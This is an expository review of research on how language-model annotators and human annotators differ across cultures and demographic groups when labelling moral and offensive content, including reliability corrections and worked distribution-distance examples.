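# Cultural and minority skew when language models label moral content

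## Moral labels, model annotators and why readers disagree

Annotation means attaching a label or rating to a text, such as "offensive" or "expresses loyalty". AI developers need many labelled texts to train and test systems. For years they paid people to do the labelling, but much of that work now goes to model annotators, which are language models prompted to give the label a human annotator would otherwise give. The choice of annotator matters little for tasks such as identifying the language of a comment, but it matters a good deal for value-laden text, because the label then depends on the reader's moral or social views as well as on the words. Labels have a skew when they systematically match some groups' readings more closely than others'. Checking model annotators for skew requires comparing their labels with human labels, which have skews of their own.

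Moral labels come in several forms. Annotators may mark a comment as offensive, hateful or sexist, either with a yes or no or on a scale. They may judge whether the conduct a text describes is socially acceptable. They may pick the better of two answers to a question. Or they may record which values a passage expresses, whether or not they share those values.

For that last task most researchers use moral foundations, a psychological scheme that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (often called purity). *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions its annotators used. Care is about avoiding physical and emotional harm to others, loyalty is about cooperating within a group and competing with outsiders, authority is about deferring to legitimate authorities and high-status people, and purity is about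 avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. A 2023 revision of the theory split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit), so some datasets have five foundations and others six. One text can involve several foundations. If a post praises a soldier who refused to fire on a crowd, one reader might label it "care" and another might label it "authority" because the soldier defied authority.

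### One comment on its way to a training set

In a social media comment from the D3CODE dataset, the writer asks rhetorically whether growing American support for "adultery (abortion, same sex marriage, even theft)" changes God's law at all. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in eight world regions whether the comment was offensive, and how their project handled it illustrates fairly well how annotation works in general.

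The team first chose the texts and wrote the instructions (the codebook). Raters scored each comment on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of them received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half used their own. Each person rated 40 comments, with five plainly harmless ones mixed in as attention checks, and the team dropped anyone who failed one. At least three people from each region rated every comment, so each comment received at least 24 ratings.

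Those ratings form a label distribution, which is the share of annotators, or of a model's probability, that falls on each possible label. Most projects then reduce it to a majority label, the most common answer. The majority in each of the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups called the comment about God's law offensive, while the majority in each of Oceania, Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the "Sinosphere" did not. If a company had hired annotators from only one of these regions, its label for the comment would have depended on which region it chose.

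In a training file, the comment becomes one line with a text and a label. A classifier trained on the file learns to give that label to that text and to similar texts. Developers use preference labels in training in much the same way, and call them AI feedback when a model supplies them.

Three people's ratings are weak evidence of what a region thinks about a single comment. Reliability is how far a group's average rating would stay the same if other members of the group had rated the texts. Three different Western Europeans might well have judged the comment the opposite way, so the regional patterns across thousands of comments deserve more weight than a flipped label on any one of them.

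### How a model annotator is prompted and read

A model annotator gets its codebook in the prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a typical one: a definition of the concept, when to answer Yes, when to answer No, which cases are borderline, and the exact words allowed as labels. Researchers comparing models with people usually give both the same labels to choose from. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) did this for moral judgements, using the labels from the human annotators' sheets.

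The prompt's wording also determines whose judgement the model is asked to imitate. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about sexism in Arabic YouTube comments in three ways. One prompt asked whether the comment was sexist. Another said that three Arabic speakers had judged it and asked how many had answered yes. The third showed examples of one annotator's labels and asked how that person would label the comment. A related technique, sociodemographic prompting, tells the model to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age, education or country.

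The simplest way to get the label is to read what the model writes. Another way is to use the model's probabilities. A language model produces text piece by piece, and before each piece it computes a probability for every possible continuation. If the options are the letters A to E, a researcher can treat the probabilities of those five letters as a label distribution, say 60% on D and 10% on each of the others.

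The two readings can disagree. A base model, trained only to predict text, tends to continue straight from the question to a letter. Released "instruct" models have also had instruction tuning (further training on examples of instructions answered well) and usually preference tuning (further training towards answers that people or other models have preferred). Such a model may open with a preamble or a refusal, which makes the probabilities at the first position a poor guide to the letter it finally writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these first-position probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models. It warned especially about sensitive topics, where refusals are likely, and moral labelling covers many such topics.

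Language models also tend to concentrate probability on a few answer options where human opinion is spread out, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes from earlier work. This is called mode collapse when a model's answers cover fewer options than people's answers or its training text would, and preference tuning is a suspected cause. Researchers can work around it by asking the model to state percentages for the options, or by sampling its answer many times and counting the results. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared the two methods in 120 settings. Stated percentages came closer to the spread of human labels, while repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label. Any figure for group alignment, which is how closely a model's labels match those of annotators from a given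 group, therefore depends partly on how the researcher extracted the labels.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

The best evidence that human readings differ by culture comes from the same project as the comment about God's law. Davani's team recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, with at least 500 in each region and quotas for age and gender, and had them rate 4,554 English comments. Participants then filled in a 36-item questionnaire on how much they cared about each moral foundation.

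Ratings varied substantially by region, and Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral values shaped that variation. They also sorted the participants into six clusters by their questionnaire answers. Most people in the cluster that endorsed the foundations most strongly came from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African groups, while most in the cluster that endorsed them least came from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

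People from the same region still disagreed a great deal. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. North Americans and sub-Saharan Africans each agreed with people from their own region about a third more than with outsiders, while the Sinosphere group showed no difference. A rater's region therefore only slightly predicts how they will score a comment. Davani's team cites a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues, which similarly found that interpretations of online hate varied by country, but more by individual. A small regional difference can still change the majority view on a close case, and regional majorities split most often on comments that mention religious, gender or sexual groups.

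Several features of the design limit how far these figures generalize. Half of the comments came from a pool chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so ordinary comments would split raters less often. All the comments were in English. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, against 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. English comments were probably not harder for North Americans, so some raters elsewhere may have guessed instead of choosing that option. Country is also only a proxy for culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on the subject and found none that explicitly defined culture; most used region or language as a proxy.

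### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

When two annotators disagree about the comment on God's law, the cause may be carelessness, if one of them clicked without reading. It may also be ambiguity in the text or the codebook, since the writer could be sincere or mocking a preacher, and "offensive" could mean offensive to the rater or to the people mentioned. Or the annotators may differ in values, if both understand the comment and the instructions in the same way but disagree over whether it is offensive to list same-sex marriage alongside theft.

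Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make this distinction in more detail, drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews. They suggest training or replacing careless annotators, using better instructions or fuller texts to resolve ambiguity, and tightening the instructions when annotators' values differ. Tighter instructions make sense if a project wants one policy applied consistently. They make less sense if the aim is to learn what people think, because annotators would then apply the instructions instead of their own views. Managers often don't check why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who mistook widespread disagreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

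Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset allows a reasonable estimate of how much annotators disagree through carelessness. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each of 6,731 Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments as sexist or not. Every annotator scored above 95% on hidden test comments with a clear answer, and annotators repeated their earlier label 93% of the time when shown a comment again in a later batch. Yet they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%. This gap looks much more like a difference in their thresholds for sexism than like inattention, although clear-cut test comments cannot show how carefully people label borderline ones.

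Preference data show a similar pattern. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that over 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Separating ambiguity from values is harder. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) tried to do this statistically, and the result depended on what counted as an error. The ambiguity of the item mattered most when labels were compared with a shared correct label, but disagreement came mainly from stable personal tendencies when they were compared with each annotator's own considered view.

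The two are probably mixed with moral foundations. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) examined 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators and found lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness.

### What a majority vote throws away

Suppose ten people read the comment about God's law. Seven call it offensive and three do not.

| Readers who answer "offensive" | Label distribution | Majority label on file |
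|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% / 0% | offensive |
| 7 of 10 | 70% / 30% | offensive |
| 6 of 10 | 60% / 40% | offensive |

Once the team has kept only the right-hand column, nobody can tell a 7 to 3 split from a unanimous verdict. Suppose the three dissenters are the group's religious conservatives, and the group splits the same way over 100 such comments. The three have supplied 300 of the 1,000 judgements, but none of the 100 labels on file matches theirs, so a model that always agrees with them scores zero.

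Real projects rarely have ten readers per text. If a population splits 70 to 30 on a text, three randomly chosen annotators will all come from the larger side 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and no dissent will appear even if the project records each person's label. About 22% of the time, at least two of the three will come from the smaller side, which flips the majority label. This chance variation is one reason near-identical texts can get opposite labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an example of two similar sentences, only one of which is labeled hate speech by majority vote.

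Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators in existing datasets. They scored each annotator's agreement with the majority, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a dataset of positive and negative sentiment, a milder subject than morality, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This gap is statistically significant but modest compared with the spread within each group, and they found no significant gap by gender or politics. There is a stronger hint of demographic skew in safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups consider unsafe some items that the majority label records as safe, and that the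 majority label most closely matched the views of the largest groups in the pool, including white people and graduates.

Recruitment introduces skew before annotators label anything. Trager and colleagues began with 27 undergraduates, trained them for two months, and kept five for most of the work, chosen partly because they agreed well with the others. The annotators were more liberal than the average American and came from wealthier families, which the team, to its credit, disclosed. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 78 datasets with no information about who the annotators were, more than half of the total. It also counts 48 that use a simple majority vote and nine that delete the texts annotators disagreed on.

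Researchers also choose how to combine annotators' labels. Trager and colleagues record a foundation when at least half of a comment's annotators chose it, and under that rule only 323 of 16,123 comments count as expressing purity. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) used the same corpus but counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator chose it.

A model annotator should therefore be compared with the labels a project would otherwise have collected, from the people it could afford to hire and with the voting rule it would have used. Holding the model to the standard of a perfectly representative panel would be unfair, because hardly any project has ever assembled one. Even the fairer comparison can mislead if it relies on a single score. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators were all between 20 and 31, with two men to every woman. Measured against their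 majority labels, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 out of 1, and a smaller Arabic model trained on those labels scored 0.77. The smaller model tended to miss implicit sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra too often applied the label "sexist" to religious advice about modest dress, even though its prompt contained the annotators' own definition.

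## Everyday conduct judged by volunteers from 87 countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied which groups of people agree most with the labels in moral datasets and with the models that now produce such labels. They collected 16,299 annotations from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. Of these, 484 volunteers labelled possible hate speech, and the other 612 gave 11,294 ratings of everyday conduct in 300 situations. The team concluded that datasets and models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and that non-binary people and non-native English speakers are among the worst matched.

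The ratings of everyday conduct only partly support this conclusion. Some groups gave so few ratings that their averages were very noisy, and noise lowers a group's match with any model, however well the model reflects the group's views.

### Where the situations and labels came from

The 300 situations come from the dataset in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which is built from 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday life. The descriptions come from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Typical ones are "banning my ex from my Spotify account" and "not wanting to do household chores". Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about the situations, each combining an action with a judgement, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

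Workers then labelled the action in each rule on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". They had to record the judgement the rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it. They separately estimated what portion of people would probably agree. A "bad" label in Social Chemistry therefore means that the rule's writer thought the action was bad, and is weaker evidence of what the labellers thought.

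Forbes and colleagues limited the project to the English-speaking cultures of North America and never presented these norms as the world's. Of their 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used the same labels to train Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry. They describe the people who made these judgements as mostly educated, white American crowd workers, and they list limited cultural awareness among Delphi's failings. Delphi matched 92.8% of the labels it had not seen in training, while GPT-4, given no examples, matched 79.5%.

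Santy's team picked only situations from Social Chemistry that workers had marked as "controversial", meaning that about half of people would agree with the rule. They balanced the sample across the moral foundations. Group differences probably look larger here than they would for ordinary situations, as with the disputed comments in Davani's project.

The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves. The advertisement read "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" Each participant was asked to rate 25 situations from "It's very bad" to "It's very good". After each answer, the site showed how an AI and other people from the same country had responded, which may have nudged later answers towards both. Over 70% of the ratings came from people who had lived longest in an English-speaking country. Only participants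 in the United States were asked about their ethnicity, so the White and Black groups are American.

### From ratings to a correlation

Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings for each situation. On "Telling a woman what to do", women averaged −1.33, closest to "It's bad", and men averaged −0.38, closest to "It's okay". The team then compared each group's averages, across all the situations it had rated, with the Social Chemistry labels, Delphi's outputs and GPT-4's labels for the same situations.

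Pearson's correlation (r) measured how closely a model's judgments aligned with a group's. It equals 1 when the two sets of judgments rise and fall together in a perfectly linear way, and 0 when they have no linear relation. A model scores well with a group if it is harsher on the situations that the group judges more harshly.

Correlation does not reflect the overall level of the ratings. If a group rates four situations −2, −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them −1, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1 even though the model is more lenient every time. A stricter group could therefore find a model's labels consistently too lax and still show high alignment. Some later studies compare whole label distributions, which can detect such a shift.

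### What GPT-4 matched

GPT-4's correlation was 0.71 with native English speakers and 0.64 with everyone else. Among Americans, it was 0.70 with White annotators and 0.57 with Black annotators. The team also grouped annotators by the country where they had lived longest, using cultural clusters from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The correlation was 0.74 for English-speaking countries and 0.47 for both the Latin American and the African Islamic clusters.

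The correlation was also 0.74 for the Confucian cluster, which includes China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Protestant Europe (0.67) and Catholic Europe (0.68) were both lower, which does not fit a simple account in which GPT-4 has Western morals. The results by religion complicate that account further, because the correlation for Muslim volunteers was 0.72, about the same as the 0.73 for Christians, even though the African Islamic cluster ranked lowest among the country clusters.

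The human labels in Social Chemistry correlated at 0.76 with the ratings of native English speakers and 0.62 with those of other annotators, twice GPT-4's gap. The gap between White and Black annotators was 0.12 for the human labels and 0.13 for GPT-4. On these figures, using GPT-4 instead of the American crowd workers would not have worsened the skew toward native English speakers.

GPT-4 showed a smaller ethnic gap on hate speech, where volunteers labelled 300 examples from an existing dataset. Its correlations were low for all of these groups: 0.38 with White annotators, 0.37 with Black annotators, 0.42 with native English speakers and 0.36 with non-native speakers. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) later reused these annotations to test other models.

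Some of the country figures appear unstable. When Santy's team grouped people by where they lived at the time instead of where they had lived longest, the Latin American correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.59 and the Baltic one fell from 0.71 to 0.33. If the correlations reflected real cultural differences, counting migrants differently should not change them that much.

### Why small groups score lower

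Black volunteers gave 465 ratings of the 300 situations, or about 1.6 per situation, and White volunteers gave 3,102, or about 10.3 per situation. An average of one or two ratings mostly reflects who happened to answer, so a model could predict Black Americans' average view perfectly and still correlate poorly with the Black volunteers' averages.

The size of this effect depends on reliability. Suppose each rating is the group's true average for that situation plus a personal deviation. Let α be the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between situations, so that 1 − α is the personal share. Averaging k ratings leaves the first share alone and divides the second by k. The reliability of the average, R, is then:

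R = α / (α + (1 − α)/k) = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

The right-hand version is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910. If α is 0.5, a single rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.91.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula against data. For each of 353 word pairs, they twice collected 13 ratings of how similar the words were. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the whole curve of reliability against the number of ratings averaged. Word similarity is far less contentious than morality, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same.

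The next step is to work out what an unreliable average does to a correlation. Personal deviations do not change how a group's averages vary together with the model's labels, at least if the deviations are random. They do make the averages more spread out, and a correlation divides by that spread. The observed correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by the square root of R. Dividing by the square root of R reverses this:

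corrected r = observed r / √R

Psychologists call this correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. His full version also divides by the square root of the other list's reliability. Omitting that step matters little for comparing groups, because any noise in GPT-4's labels affects its correlation with every group in roughly the same way.

In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) adapted the correction to compare annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who had labelled facial expressions. They point out that raters who agree little with each other will agree just as little with a perfect replica of their own pool. Low agreement between two groups is therefore weak evidence of cultural difference until it is divided by the agreement within each group.

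### The gaps after correction

Santy and colleagues did not make this correction. The rough calculation below uses their published counts and agreement coefficients (Krippendorff's alpha). It assumes that each group's ratings covered the 300 situations evenly, and it treats alpha as the reliability of a single rating.

For Black annotators, k is 465 / 300 = 1.55 and α is 0.52, so the formula gives an R of 0.63. Dividing the observed 0.57 by the square root of R, 0.79, gives 0.72. For White annotators, k is 10.3 and α is 0.55, so R is 0.93 and the same correction raises the observed 0.70 to 0.73. The correction reduces the gap between the two groups from 0.13 to about 0.01.

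The language gap also shrinks, from 0.07 to 0.02. Native English speakers gave about 24 ratings per situation, so their figure barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.72. Other volunteers gave about seven and agreed with each other less, and their figure rises from 0.64 to 0.70.

The same calculation gives an impossible corrected correlation of 1.03 for the African Islamic cluster, which has 316 ratings and an α of 0.20. The error comes largely from assuming even coverage.

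The paper's significance tests show this. A correlation of 0.47 across 300 situations would have a p-value far below one in a trillion, but the published value is 0.0044, after an adjustment for running 49 tests. That value fits a correlation across only about 64 situations. The cluster's volunteers had apparently rated those 64 about five times each and the other 236 not at all. This is plausible because the site was designed to draw a third of each person's situations from those that people in the same demographic group had already rated.

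The table's last column repeats the correction with the number of situations that the p-values imply for each group.

| Group | Ratings | α | Observed r with GPT-4 | Corrected, even coverage | Corrected, implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| White (US) | 3,102 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
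| Black (US) | 465 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Latin American countries | 281 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| African Islamic countries | 316 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.03 | 0.63 |

The gaps by language and ethnicity stay small in the last column, at 0.03 and 0.04, and sampling error could easily explain both. The gap by education is also small after correction. The observed correlation was 0.61 for volunteers with PhDs and 0.69 for those with a college education, but the corrected figures are 0.72 and 0.71.

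The Latin American and African Islamic figures remain below the English-speaking one, though the evidence is thin. At the study's average of about 18 ratings per volunteer, the 281 ratings for the Latin American cluster, which includes the Philippines, would come from only about 15 people. If GPT-4 matched volunteers in these two clusters as well as it matched people from English-speaking countries, a figure of 0.47 or lower would still turn up roughly one time in twenty for the Latin American cluster and one time in six for the African Islamic cluster. With nine clusters, it would not be surprising if one or two scored this low by chance. A real gap is still quite possible, but the study was too small outside the English-speaking world to settle the matter.

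The same correction leaves a larger gap in the human labels. Social Chemistry's labels correlate at 0.77 with the judgments of native English speakers and 0.67 with those of others, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The American crowd workers' labels therefore show the clearest skew by language in these data, and GPT-4 shows much less.

### How far to trust the correction

Corrected correlations can be very unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72 in a simulation where the true correlation was 0.80. That simulation used values typical of psychological tests of self-control, but small groups of annotators cause the same instability.

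One reason is that reliability is an estimate. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the standard margin of error treats reliability as a known constant and can be much too narrow when the estimate is imprecise. The African Islamic α of 0.20 probably comes from fewer than 20 people. A true value of 0.10 would raise the corrected correlation from 0.63 to 0.79, and a true value of 0.30 would lower it to 0.57.

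The correction also depends on the choice of agreement coefficient. Wong and Paritosh note that the Spearman-Brown formula is proven only for intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on graded scales. Krippendorff's alpha is close to intraclass correlation if it counts "bad" against "very bad" as a smaller disagreement than "bad" against "very good". If it counted every mismatch equally, it would usually be lower here, and the correction would be too large.

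The formulas also treat the members of a group as interchangeable and their deviations as independent. But when the same fifteen volunteers rate many situations, each situation does not get a new random sample of people. If several of them happen to be devout, or are friends who found the site together, their shared leanings will look like the view of the region. Showing people their compatriots' answers makes such dependence more likely. No correction can make up for who chose to take part. People in Lagos or Lima who would judge an AI's morals for fun on an American university's website may be unusual there, and Santy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is self-selected.

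Even a perfectly corrected correlation would only measure how well GPT-4 matched a group's average. An α of 0.20 means that people from the African Islamic cluster agreed little with one another, so a model that matched their average exactly would still contradict many of them. The observed correlation understates how well GPT-4 matched the group's average, but the corrected one overstates how well it matched a typical member.

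### Later models

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations old, so companies cannot use its correlations to determine which groups a current model would match.

In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, on 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, each of which 50 American workers had labelled. They asked the models what portion of people would agree with each rule, then measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

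All 11 models came closest to people under 40, and nine of them came closest to people aged 18 to 29. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while the other three, including GPT-4o, came closest to people earning under $30,000. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger, wealthier adults.

The age result agrees with what Santy's team found, and group size alone probably doesn't explain it, since the largest age group among all of Social Chemistry's workers was 30 to 39. The income result is much less convincing because three of the 11 models fall at the opposite end of the income scale. Some group always comes closest, and the comparison doesn't account for how few people each income bracket contained.

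More fundamentally, neither result can safely be read as a match in moral outlook. The human annotators' agreement on these answers was −0.03, slightly worse than chance, so they had almost no shared sense of which rules were more popular. A group can still come out closest to a model because both tend to give high estimates or both tend to give low ones. Forbes and colleagues had found that women and city dwellers expected slightly more people to agree with the rules than other workers did. Galarnyk's measure picks up such differences in level, which correlation misses, but they concern how popular people think a rule is and may be weak evidence of whether they hold to it themselves.

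Work on content moderation suggests that the best-matched group may also depend on the model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) ranked human annotators by similarity to each model, then checked what share of each of ten demographic groups fell in the most similar quarter. It reports that misalignment with demographic groups persists across models and tasks, but in one comparison the most similar groups differed between models.

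## Whose ratings 23 open models reproduce, with and without a profile

Santy's team compared models with each group's average rating. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared whole label distributions instead. It tested 23 open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The team used 11 matched pairs of base and instruct versions to see what the instruct versions' extra training changed, and also tested one more instruct model.

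Each model rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, first with no information about the rater and then as a person of a given gender, age, race or education. Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. When given a profile, instruct models often moved away from the ratings of the minority group they were meant to represent. Stereotyping explains only part of this shift.

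### Who rated the texts

The human ratings come from a collection that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, assembled from five existing datasets, using the same categories of gender, age, race and education throughout. Occhipinti's team kept three of the five tasks, all with five-point scales:

| Task | Texts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 12,489 |
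| Politeness | 3,718 workplace emails | 23,896 |
| Intimacy | 1,992 tweets | 11,355 |

The team dropped groups with too few annotators, including non-binary and Hispanic people, people who had not finished high school and people over 70. The published total after filtering is 43,402 ratings by 971 people, slightly less than the sum of the three rows.

Pei and Jurgens collected the offensiveness and politeness ratings for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), recruiting participants online to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each person in the offensiveness task read 50 comments and rated how offensive they personally found each one. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they expected participants' backgrounds to matter most there.

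Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White participants did, while men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. But a sample of 262 people that mirrors the US population contains only about 30 Black people. The published margins of error are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if each person's 50 ratings came from 50 different people.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

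To compare a model with a group, Occhipinti's team used the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. Confusing "not offensive at all" with "very offensive" therefore costs four times as much as confusing two neighbouring options. For a scale with K options, the formula is:

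EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|

Here P₁ is the model's probability for the lowest option, P₂ its probability for the lowest two together, and so on. The Q values are the same running totals for the human group, and the sum stops one short of the top option, where both totals are 1. The largest possible distance is K − 1, when the two distributions sit at opposite ends. The team converted the distance into a similarity score:

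s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

A score of 1 means identical distributions and 0 means opposite extremes.

The paper's example is a profane Reddit comment whose writer hopes that certain laws get struck down and that old, "pseudo-religious" men stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). The lower rows show Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities.

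| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Model, "man" | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Model, "woman" | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If A counts as 0, B as 0.25 and so on up to 1, men and women both average 0.375. Comparing averages would show no difference between them, although the men chose the middle of the scale and half of the women chose A.

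With the "man" profile, the model's running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The differences are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35. Dividing that sum by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives s = 0.91.

With the "woman" profile, the model's totals are 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1, and the women's are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. The differences add up to 1.30, so s is 0.675. The published figure of 0.67 differs slightly because of rounding in the probabilities.

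Without a profile, the model scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, so both profiles improved the match. But the "woman" profile raised the score a little and still represented the women badly. With that profile, the model put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all", an answer that half of the women rejected.

The team measured the probabilities that the models gave the five letters at the first position of the answer and did not compare them with written answers. In every instruct model, the five letters together had at least 99.7% of the probability, so refusals and preambles were not a problem here.

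### Which groups the models matched without a profile

The gaps were largest between racial groups. Averaged over the three tasks, base models scored 0.089 higher when compared with White annotators than with Black annotators. Closing that gap would require moving more than a third of the probability by one step on the scale. For instruct models the gap was 0.047, which would require moving just under a fifth.

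When the team pooled the tasks, every model's ratings were closest to those of college-educated annotators. Gender made almost no difference, with average gaps below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruct models were closest to the youngest.

The results varied considerably by task, which the pooled figures don't show. On politeness and intimacy, all 12 instruct models were closer to White than to Black annotators. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 were, and the average gap fell to 0.023. The education pattern also reversed on offensiveness, where nine of the 12 models were closest to people with a high-school education or less. Offensiveness is the most similar of the three tasks to moral labelling, and it gives the weakest evidence that models default to the ratings of White, college-educated people.

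### Why unequal group sizes inflate the gaps

As in Santy's study, small groups score lower partly because fewer of their members rated each text. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment B, half would rate it C, and a model predicts exactly that split. The model scores 1 against the whole group. If only one member rated the comment, the human distribution is all B or all C, and the same prediction scores 0.875. This loss of 0.125 comes only from having fewer raters, yet it is larger than the White–Black gap in base models.

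The real data have this imbalance. Each comment in the offensiveness task had about nine ratings, roughly six or seven from White participants and about one from a Black participant.

A model that puts all its probability on one option doesn't have this problem. Its distance from a group is the average distance between its answer and each person's rating, and the number of people rating the text changes that average only by chance. Instruct models are closer to this case because they concentrate their probability on one or two options, so correcting for group size should shrink their gaps less.

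Occhipinti and colleagues made that correction by randomly keeping one annotator per group for each text, recalculating the results, and averaging them over 20 draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed, so the team attributed most of them to the number of annotators. The instruct models' racial gaps also shrank, but still favoured White annotators in every model. The gap favouring college-educated annotators reversed in two instruct models. The direction of the instruct models' racial gap is therefore fairly reliable, but the sizes 0.089 and 0.047 are not.

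Another check counted a model as correct only when its most probable option was the group's most common rating. Most base-model gaps closed again, and the racial gaps in instruct models remained. This check removes any advantage from spreading probability widely. It does not equalize group sizes, which matters because the most common of seven ratings is easier to predict than one person's rating, so the comparison with one annotator per group is better evidence.

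### What a profile does to the ratings

Sociodemographic prompting, which tells a model to answer as someone else, takes little effort and seems an obvious remedy if the model leans towards White annotators. The team added a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" and measured how much s changed against the named group.

Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models reproduce annotators' ratings, and base models improved on average for every group. Among the 12 instruct models, profiles helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect was near zero because small gains for some groups offset losses for others. When told to answer as a Black annotator, instruct models scored 0.033 lower against Black annotators' ratings than they did with no profile. The loss was 0.074 on offensiveness, and for the profile of a Black woman it was 0.087.

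Occhipinti and colleagues attribute to stereotypes the fact that these profiles raised models' ratings by more than the groups' own ratings exceeded the overall human mean. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above that mean on a scale from 0 to 1, but the "Black" profile raised instruct models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated almost exactly at the mean, yet the "woman" profile raised ratings by 0.039.

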